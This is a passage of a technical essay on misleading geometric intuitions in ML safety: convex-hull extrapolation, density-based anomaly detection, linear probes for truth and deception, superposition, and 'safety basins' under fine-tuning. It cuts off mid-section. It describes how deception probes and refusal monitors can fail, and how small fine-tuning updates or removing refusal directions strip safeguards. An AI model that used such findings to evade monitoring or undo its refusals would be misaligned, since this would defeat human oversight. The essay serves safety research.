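On the textbook plot, a new input is between old ones if it lies between the leftmost and rightmost dots. With 10 random dots, this happens 82% of the time. The usual generalization is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average

a₁x₁ + … + a_Nx_N, with all aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σaᵢ = 1,

of the training inputs x₁, …, x_N. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the dots. Many people call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation, and expect extrapolation to be much less reliable. (Confusingly, "interpolation" can also mean fitting the training data exactly.)

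In high dimensions, almost every new input is outside the convex hull of the training data. With standard Gaussian data in d dimensions, a new point is about √d from the centre. It is outside the hull if no training input lies beyond the plane that passes through it at right angles to the line from the centre. Each training input lies beyond that plane with the probability that a single Gaussian number exceeds √d, which shrinks roughly as e^(−d/2). Enclosing a typical new point therefore takes at least about 1,300 training samples in 10 dimensions and about 10²³ in 100.

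Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, give a similar result for data spread evenly through a ball. As d grows, a new point almost never lies in the hull of fewer than 2^(d/2)/d samples, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. (They add that more samples than this are enough, but the argument with the plane shows that a ball in 100 dimensions needs something like 10⁹⁵.)

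They also tested real images. From the 512 values that a trained ResNet-18 computes for each image, they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. CIFAR-10 had 50,000 training images and ImageNet had a million.

| Values used | Gaussian samples needed, at least about | CIFAR-10 test images inside | ImageNet test images inside |
|---|---|---|---|
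| 10 | 1,300 | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 260,000 | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 46 million | 0% | 1% |

Networks classify these test images well, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor sign of whether a prediction will be right.

Balestriero and colleagues found that the problem remains when data such as images lie on a curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Even for data on a one-dimensional curve, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. A circle is an extreme case, since a new point on it is outside the hull of the others however many there are. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point with a two-dimensional drawing.

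Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data hide whether a point lies in the convex hull of the others. None of the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube lies in the convex hull of the rest. Yet when Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners with eight popular methods, every plot made some corners look as if they lay between others.

One objection is that the convex hull is the wrong notion of "between". For example, if 100 samples are evenly spaced on a circle, a new point on the circle is outside their hull by at most 0.05% of the radius and has a close neighbour on each side. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that all test images fall outside the hull of the training images, but describes the extrapolation as limited. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which concerns where to trust a fitted model, notes that the hull may be too conservative and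 considers an enlarged one. The hull also contains inputs that it shouldn't, such as the average of two training photographs, which looks like a double exposure.

This objection seems right, but it also undermines the original inference. If "between" no longer means inside the convex hull of the training points, it has to mean something like "where the model has learned the right rule", and the positions of the training points alone don't determine that. In 100 dimensions, 100 noiseless examples are enough to determine a linear rule everywhere, although it would take 10²³ examples to enclose a typical new point.

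### The most probable input

A density model is a network that learns to assign each input a probability density, also called its likelihood. A simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs would then be to flag any with a low density.

The trouble is that the densest point can be unlike any sample. Consider images of pure static with 3,072 pixel values, each an independent Gaussian with variance 1 around mid-grey. If x is an image's difference from mid-grey, then

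log p(x) = constant − |x|²/2.

The image with the highest density is therefore uniform grey. A typical sample has |x|² of about 3,072, so the grey image's density is about e^1536, or 10^667, times that of a typical sample. A person would immediately pick out the grey image as the odd one, but the alarm would score it as the most familiar.

A whole foreign dataset can have the same advantage. If someone mixes in fainter static with half the variance, its log-density is higher by 768 on average, while the difference between two images typically varies by only about 44. Practically every foreign image is then denser than practically every real one. This near certainty depends on the high dimension, since with a single pixel the foreign image would be denser only 61% of the time.

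Nalisnick and colleagues reported a real case in a 2019 paper. Density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen. In a follow-up the same year, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that familiar inputs lie in the model's typical set, which need not contain its densest points. For data with entropy H, the typical set contains the inputs for which

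|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) and ε is a chosen tolerance. For the static, this is the thin shell in which nearly all Gaussian samples lie. Their test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. It detected the foreign data in several cases where plain likelihood had failed.

The test can accept an abnormal input. For example, an image that is uniform grey except for one pixel value 55 standard deviations away passes because it has the same density as ordinary static. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that typical sets are hard to define usefully for general distributions, and that nobody had yet made the idea work for single inputs from such distributions.

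Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) doubt that typical sets explain the house-number result. That explanation assumes that pictures of house numbers have a high density under the distribution that produced the CIFAR-10 photographs. They think it more likely that the models estimated the density wrongly. If so, the Gaussian example is mathematically correct but doesn't explain the failure, which has less to do with dimension than it seems.

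Le Lan and Dinh (2021) object that even a perfect density model can't guarantee that an alarm will detect anomalies, because density depends on how we write the data down, even in one dimension. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If we record its square instead, the density at 0.0001 is 100 times the density at 1, although the information is the same. We could also choose coordinates in which every possible input has the same density, and then neither a density threshold nor a typicality test could distinguish one input from another.

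### Reliability inside the training distribution

Developers may argue that a system is safe because it is reliable inside its training distribution and a detector will flag anything outside. If "inside" means within the convex hull of the training data, the reliability claim covers almost no real inputs. If it means in a region of high probability density, the claim may cover a blank grey image and exclude every ordinary image.

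The claim makes more sense about a source of inputs than about a region. If a system makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on further inputs from the same source is below about 0.03%. This holds in any number of dimensions. But the bound is on the average error rate, so it would still allow 300,000 mistakes in a billion uses. It also doesn't cover inputs that someone selects, such as adversarial examples. Harmless overfitting is another exception, because a network that exactly fits a mislabelled training example will repeat the error on that input while its average accuracy stays high.

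The second claim needs an assumption about what foreign sources might produce. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no detector can guarantee better-than-chance performance against every possible foreign source. This is because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs accepts the other 95%, and a foreign source might produce only inputs like those.

Detectors can still catch particular kinds of foreign input. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that a score based on the gradient of the log-density has done well on various benchmarks, despite the criticism of typical sets. For the static, the length of this gradient is |x|, so the score would detect the uniform grey image but miss the one with a single extreme pixel. A good benchmark result is therefore evidence about the kinds of foreign data in the benchmark. Anyone who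 relies on the detector for safety also has to argue that the dangerous inputs will resemble that data.

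## Finding concepts by drawing a line through activations

A density model scores an input without using the network that will act on it. Safety researchers also look inside that network for signs that it is processing a false statement or composing a deceptive answer. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now considers such tools more urgent because its newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

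Researchers often support these tools with a plot. They give a language model a few hundred true and false statements, record the activations at one layer, and draw each statement as a dot. The true and false statements form separate clusters that a straight line can divide. The plot alone does not establish that the model represents truth or that the same line will sort new statements.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. A linear probe computes

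p(x) = σ(θ·x + b),

where x is the list of activations, θ and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe answers "true" when p(x) is above ½, so its boundary is a hyperplane, the flat counterpart of the line in the drawing. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which the network represents a concept, with activations farther along it when the concept is present. The θ of a successful probe is a candidate for such a direction, but it may separate the examples without playing any part in the network's own computation.

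### Separating meaningless labels

If a line on paper separates 20 crosses from 20 circles, the two groups almost certainly differ in some systematic way. The same inference fails in a space with more dimensions than there are examples. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a hyperplane can separate, a result now known as Cover's theorem after a paper he published in 1965. For p points in n dimensions, the count is

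S(p, n) = 2·[C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in the plane.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose we add a point to p labelled points. If some hyperplane that separates the old labels passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so S(p+1, n) = S(p, n) + S(p, n−1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

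When p is at most n + 1, the sum equals 2ᵖ, the number of possible labellings. The table gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate.

| Points | In 2 dimensions | In 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 100% |
| 400 | effectively 0 | 100% |
| 8,194 | effectively 0 | 50% |
| 9,000 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

Some language models have 4,096 activations at each layer. A linear probe on that many activations can perfectly fit "true" and "false" labels for 400 statements, even if a coin toss decided each label.

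Plotting the result can make it look even better. With 400 labels to match and 4,096 numbers to adjust, we can find a direction along which all the "true" examples share one value and all the "false" examples share another. If the activations are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, the two values are about 6 standard deviations apart. But new examples form a single cluster halfway between them.

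Testing the probe on held-out examples exposes this failure, because a probe trained on coin-toss labels gets only half of them right. Cover also asked when the training examples settle a new point's label, meaning that every hyperplane that separates the training examples puts the new point on the same side. In 4,096 dimensions, 400 examples never settle it. For random labels, he found that nearly all new points remain unsettled until there are about two examples per dimension. His formula implies that reducing the unsettled share to 10% takes about 11 examples per dimension, or 45,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. Cover notes that this leaves out the clustering of real classes and the tendency of training to put the boundary midway between them, both of which help in practice.

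### Testing a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, published some of the best-known plots of this kind. They wrote simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded activations in the LLaMA-2 models. Their plots show the first two principal components, which they computed without using the labels. A line in a fixed plane can separate only a minute share of the labellings of several hundred points, so Cover's theorem doesn't undermine these plots. They are good evidence that truth, or something that goes with it, produces some of the largest differences among the activations. (Marks and Tegmark had deliberately built datasets in which little else varied.)

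Many properties of a statement can correlate with its truth, including how probable a model finds the text. For statements that a city is in a country, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest model assigned to the text. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlation to −0.63. The direction that separated true statements from false ones also differed between some datasets. In the 13-billion-weight model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements each split cleanly into true and false, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-weight model, they split along a common direction. A plot of either dataset alone would have shown a clean split in both models and missed this difference.

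Marks and Tegmark tested their truth probes on subjects and sentence forms that differed from the training data. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. They also trained probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text. Where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones, these likelihood probes did worse than chance at detecting truth, so the truth probes had found something other than likelihood.

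They then tested whether the model uses the directions. They shifted the activations for a false statement along a probe's direction, far enough that the probe would score an average false statement like an average true one, and checked whether the model now labelled the statement "TRUE". They did the reverse with true statements. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the opposite label as it is for statements that really have that truth value. All the test statements are about Spanish vocabulary.

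| Training statements and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities with and without "not", difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

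Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe. The alternative subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model their directions had very different effects. Marks and Tegmark suggest that when another feature's direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its direction θ to cancel that feature. This improves the classification, but θ no longer points along the direction the network uses.

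In the last row, the direction for likely text changed the model's answers substantially, although it is a poor guide to truth in general. Passing the intervention test therefore doesn't show that a direction represents truth. The direction may have had this effect because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". A detector of common beliefs would be of little use on a model whose information is more accurate than those beliefs.

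### The most prominent split

Training a probe requires labels, and people may not know the right labels for a model that knows more than they do. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in 2023 to avoid this problem. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no". It removes the average difference between the two endings and then looks for a probe that minimizes

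[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²,

summed over the questions. The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. The second rewards confidence. The hope was that few features of the activations except knowledge would satisfy both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both the consistency and confidence conditions of contrast-consistent search. If p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the loss is zero. They point out that a linear probe may be unable to express a given property. But by Cover's theorem, this restriction is weak when examples are few: in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any property of up to about 2,000 pairs.

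The simplest experiment in "Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery" used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two standard clustering methods could separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but their accuracy fell to 50% when either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt. The clustering methods separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted whether Alice liked the film. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

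The two-cluster drawing hides this ambiguity because its dots divide into groups in only one obvious way. In thousands of dimensions, the same dots can form two clean clusters along one direction and two different clusters along another. A method without labels will tend to find whichever pair is farthest apart. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distractions by grouping the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. That helps with banana and shed, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining splits is knowledge. Checking for consistency may not identify it either, because Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people, and anybody's beliefs can be consistent.

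### More concepts than dimensions

A network can represent far more than n concepts in n dimensions. Their directions only need to be nearly perpendicular for the network to tell them apart, and far more than n directions can satisfy that. If we drew 80,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, every pair would very probably be within 6 degrees of perpendicular. The drawing wrongly suggests a limit of n concepts, because a sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular axes.

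Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. They compressed five features into two numbers and trained the network to recover them with

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the columns of W are the directions assigned to the features. When all five features were usually active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it fitted in four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, all five appeared as the corners of a pentagon.

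The pentagon shows why it matters how often features are active. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets the readings for the four inactive features to zero. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the inactive feature between them is 0.62. The same bias and ReLU then set both active features to zero and leave the inactive one positive. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, at least two of the five are active together 8% of the time. If each is absent 80% of the time, this rises to 26%.

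Interference between concepts is much milder in more dimensions. If concepts lie along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 40 active ones disturb each reading by only about a tenth of the signal, no matter how many thousands are inactive. With 4,096 active at once, the disturbance is as large as the signal. The limit is therefore mainly on how many concepts are active together. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

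### The dispute over neurons

Individual neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, most concepts must be spread over several neurons, and most neurons must take part in several concepts. Researchers began training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

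Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early examples, now thinks that he and others misread them. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames flaws in the old image classifier InceptionV1 and in the tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design and the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He also revisits a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and reports that no later neuron reads that combination back out.

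Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and about 7% have two related functions. He says these numbers depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only its strongest inputs might call it a mixture, even though it developed by extending a single idea.

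*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar result from looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and contributes "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features.

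Part of the argument is about how many neurons a model needs at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised subnetworks of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons mix concepts. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Fully explaining any one prediction therefore looks laborious, but these counts don't show that individual neurons mix concepts.

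The neuron findings don't support the rule of n axes for n concepts either. In a transformer, each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons that write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, those meanings couldn't all have perpendicular directions unless nearly all the neurons were redundant. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accordingly expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where she thinks interference would cause too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still regard neurons as having mixed meanings, and study the unwanted connections that arise when many features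 share a narrow residual stream. Probes usually read the residual stream, so crowding there affects them whichever view of neurons is right.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts don't fit on a line. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as rings. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the furthest apart, but on a ring they are neighbours, and moving forward a day is a rotation.

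A linear probe can classify points on a ring correctly without revealing that they form a ring. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, then along the direction of Monday, Monday is at 1, Sunday and Tuesday are at 0.62, and the other days are at negative values. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the rest. Someone who trained a probe like this for each day would find seven apparent concept directions and might dismiss the overlap between neighbouring days as interference, although it encodes the order of the week.

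An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that most interpretability work would need little change to handle concepts with several dimensions, as long as features still add and scale like vectors. Such concepts may matter more for controlling models. Earlier work had found that removing a single direction from a model's activations could stop it from refusing harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that refusal involves several independent directions, as well as cones in which every direction affects it. They also found that perpendicular directions are not always independent, because changing the activations along one can change those along another in later layers. So a monitor that tracks one refusal direction may miss changes in the others.

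*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the assumption that scaling a vector changes only the strength of its effect and that adding two vectors combines their effects. Hewitt trained one vector that produced four different behaviours, including a negative tone, when added to a language model's activations at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

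Hewitt's vectors came from an optimizer that was free to adjust every coordinate to get these effects. They are worst-case directions, like the changes that fool image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how a model normally represents a negative tone. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined which vectors count as natural. His result does invalidate the common inference that a vector represents a concept because adding it produces the matching behaviour. This objection applies less to Marks and Tegmark, because they didn't choose directions by the effect on the model's answers.

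### Probes on new data

How well a probe works on new data depends on how the data differ from its training examples. Marks and Tegmark's best transfers exceeded 95%, but they cite earlier truth probes that failed on statements containing the word "not". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally outperformed searches for keywords or similar text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels.

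High accuracy can also be less useful in practice than it looks on a plot, where the two clusters are usually about the same size. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of honest messages and 95% of deceptive ones, and one message in 1,000 is deceptive. Among a million messages, it flags 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones but also 49,950 honest ones, so only about 2% of the flagged messages are deceptive.

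Held-out tests can measure both kinds of error when people know the right labels. Farquhar and colleagues point out that labels are hardest to obtain for systems with knowledge that people lack. For such a system, a developer has to train and test the probe on questions people can answer, and assume that the same direction tracks the model's knowledge on the rest.

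## The claim that safe behaviour sits in a basin of weight space

People often fine-tune a finished model, changing its weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at summarising conversations. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but several groups have found that later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

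One popular picture places the safe model in the middle of a wide, flat basin in weight space. Fine-tuning moves the model across the floor, and it stays safe unless it crosses the rim. This suggests that a developer could measure the distance to the rim before fine-tuning and keep every update shorter than that.

### The safety basin

The picture comes from measurements that Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral and Vicuna) and plotted slices in random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights. At each point they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. All four models kept refusing over a range of distances around their original weights, and then the refusals disappeared abruptly. Peng and colleagues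 call the flat region a safety basin. (It isn't a basin of attraction, because nothing pulls a fine-tuned model back towards the middle.)

The flat floor and steep rim come partly from the scoring. Each request counts as either refused or not, so a model whose preference for refusing shrinks steadily keeps a perfect score until it starts to prefer complying. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins when they marked whole answers right or wrong, but smooth slopes when they used the model's probabilities. They also found basins for mathematics and coding, although Peng and colleagues had thought the shape was unique to safety. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation, because a model with random noise added still refused, even though the wording of its refusals changed.

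Peng and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so gibberish counted as unsafe. At the far ends of the range, the altered Llama 2 wrote gibberish. But halfway out in one direction, it answered in fluent English when asked for a computer-virus tutorial, so the model can leave the basin while it still writes coherently.

They summarize each model's basin with a score called VISAGE:

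VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], for α from −½ to ½.

S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse at position α along a random direction, where α = 1 means a step as long as the weight vector. The average over α leaves out points where the model refuses nothing, so it measures the depth of the basin more than its width. Peng and colleagues then average over three random directions, having found that three gave nearly the same result as eight. This agreement is unsurprising given concentration of measure, and it is little evidence about the exceptional directions.

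Peng and colleagues checked the VISAGE score against actual fine-tuning on only two models, Llama 2, which scored 85.3, and Vicuna, which scored 73.3. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make both models fail to refuse most harmful requests (85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna). With 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. VISAGE ranked the two models correctly, but a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

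"Navigating the Safety Landscape: Measuring Risks in Finetuning Large Language Models" concludes that a model remains safe "as long as the finetuning process stays within the safety basin". If the basin means all the weights at which the model is safe, this is true by definition. The claim can guide a developer only if the basin means the region seen in random slices of weight space, but then it is a claim about directions that those slices didn't sample.

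Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning, so to plot that path they switched to a slice through the original model and two fine-tuned ones. In this slice, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples moved Llama 2 out of the safe region, while fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with 100 safe ones did not. The slice follows directions set by fine-tuning, so the distance to the edge of the safe region can be very different from the distance in a random slice.

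### How far a model can move in different directions

Chen and colleagues compared random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B. They report with 99% confidence that the model's refusals stay perfectly intact in more than 90% of random directions. Such a claim needs few tests, however many dimensions there are. Testing 44 random directions and finding refusals intact in all of them would be enough, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%.

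An optimizer searched for the worst-case direction, meaning the step of a given length that did the most damage. In the resulting plot, all the tested abilities, including refusal, had collapsed at the smallest distance shown.

The fine-tuning directions lay between these extremes. The table compares three of them with the radius Chen and colleagues give for the basin. Alpaca contains ordinary instructions and answers, and AdvBench contains harmful requests.

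| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved | Effect on refusals along this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise at the basin's stated radius | 251 | mostly intact |
| Official follow-up model, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | much like random noise |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 3.14 | basin narrower and sharper |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | rapid collapse |

Judged by distance alone, the AdvBench update would look the safest of the four, although it is the most harmful. It is about 3,500 times shorter than the radius of the basin. (The radius itself is uncertain. It assumes noise of 0.003 per weight, but Chen and colleagues also give 0.01 for their result on random directions, and in the direction they tabulate the refusals stayed perfect only up to 0.001. Even the smallest of these values gives a radius of 84.)

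An update can also be close to the worst case for one ability and harmless for another. Moving along the AdvBench direction destroyed the refusals but left mathematics and coding intact. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with insecure code. The safety basin was much narrower along the direction given by insecure code than along the one given by secure code, while the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both.

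Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe the safe region as a narrow basin. They subtract the weights of a base model from those of its chat version, which has learned to refuse, and call the result the alignment direction. Llama 2 stayed safe much further along this direction than along directions produced by fine-tuning on harmful examples. They therefore penalised movement perpendicular to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. In tests where 0% to 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the penalty reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% without reducing accuracy on the intended task.

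The penalty seems to work, but the geometric argument for it is weak. Yang and colleagues treat the perpendicular directions as harmful because harmful updates had a cosine of only about 0.0006 with the alignment direction. But the random directions that Peng and colleagues found safe are also nearly perpendicular to it. Moving along the alignment direction isn't always safe either, since following it backwards leads to the base model. Taken literally, the penalty applies to all but one of several billion directions, which makes it almost a penalty on any movement, so the method may work partly by keeping updates short.

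### Why more random slices don't help

Suppose a model with n weights becomes unsafe only once its weights have moved a distance c along one particular direction, g. A random step of length r typically moves the weights only about r/√n along g, so it doesn't leave the safe basin until r is about c√n. With 7 billion weights and c = 0.003, that is about 251. The basin can therefore appear to have a radius of about 251 when tested with random steps, even though its edge is 0.003 away along g.

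Taking more slices doesn't solve the problem. A step of only 0.3 would reach the rim if its direction had a cosine of 0.01 with g, but the chance that a random direction has a cosine that large is about 1 in 10^152,000.

Chen and colleagues do prove a bound that holds in every direction, but it applies to a modified model. This smoothed model adds fresh Gaussian noise to all its weights each time it answers, with standard deviation σ for each weight. Let p be its average safety score before fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let D be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Then

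score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The proof makes no assumption about the fine-tuning data, so the bound covers deliberate attacks too.

The guarantee is very weak at realistic distances. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, it falls to 50% at D = 0.0038 and to 2% at D = 0.01. For the AdvBench update it is effectively zero. Raising it to 50% would take about 18 times as much noise, and the model would still have to score 0.9 under that noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights well outside the guaranteed region.

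A better proof couldn't strengthen the guarantee, because the model with a single rim at distance c meets the bound exactly. A stronger guarantee would require knowing more about the model than how it responds to noise. The noise has a length of about σ√n, where n is the number of weights, so the basin looks wider as n grows, but for a given σ the guaranteed distance stays the same.

### Comparing harmless fine-tuning with noise

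Chen and colleagues also expect harmless fine-tuning to do no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. If so, a basin that is wide in random directions would protect a model from harmless updates, though not from attacks.

This is a milder form of the random-direction assumption, and it doesn't follow from the purpose of the training. Fine-tuning improves one ability, but nothing in its objective limits the harm to other abilities.

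Measurements by Chen and colleagues on a small, 127-million-weight language model also contradict the assumption. They trained the model with a standard optimizer, with sharpness-aware minimization, and with random noise added to the weights at every step. They then measured each version's loss on web text like its original training data, both after adding noise to the weights and after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text. By the units in their table, the noise discussed below has a length of about 225, while fine-tuning moved the weights only 2.25.

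| Original training | Loss at first | Loss after noise | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.13 |
| Sharpness-aware | 3.08 | 3.32 | 4.47 |
| With added noise | 3.11 | 3.19 | 4.55 |

Fine-tuning did much more damage than noise 100 times as large. Still, the model trained with noise lost much less than the standard one, so flatness in random directions seems worth having. It is an imperfect guide, though, because the sharpness-aware model was more sensitive to noise than the noise-trained one but did slightly better after this amount of fine-tuning. With longer fine-tuning, the noise-trained model did better.

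### The small subspace that updates should miss

Someone who accepts all this might still think harmless fine-tuning is unlikely to move the weights far in the dangerous directions. If safety depends on only a few directions out of billions, an unrelated update should be almost perpendicular to all of them.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) formalises this reassurance as a theorem, then argues that the reassurance fails for real fine-tuning. The paper measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move. For a small update Δ, the loss of safety is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The safety-critical subspace consists of the d directions in which F is largest.

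A random step in n dimensions has, on average, a share d/n of its squared length inside the subspace. For 100 dimensions out of 7 billion, this is about 1.4 hundred-millionths of the squared length, or 0.012% of the length. A random step of length η has an expected safety loss of about

η² · (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n,

which is tiny when n is in the billions unless the eigenvalues are enormous.

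The calculation is correct for a random step and a subspace that small. But the 100 dimensions are only an illustration, and nobody knows the true number. Springer and colleagues cite a finding that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights eliminates its refusals. If the critical subspace took up 3% of the dimensions, a random step would have about 17% of its length in that subspace.

Because fine-tuning updates are not random, even the first may point partly into the subspace. Springer and colleagues focus on the harder case, in which the first update misses it.

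### How curvature bends the path

Springer and colleagues prove that an update can start out perpendicular to the critical subspace and still end up inside it. They state three requirements, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

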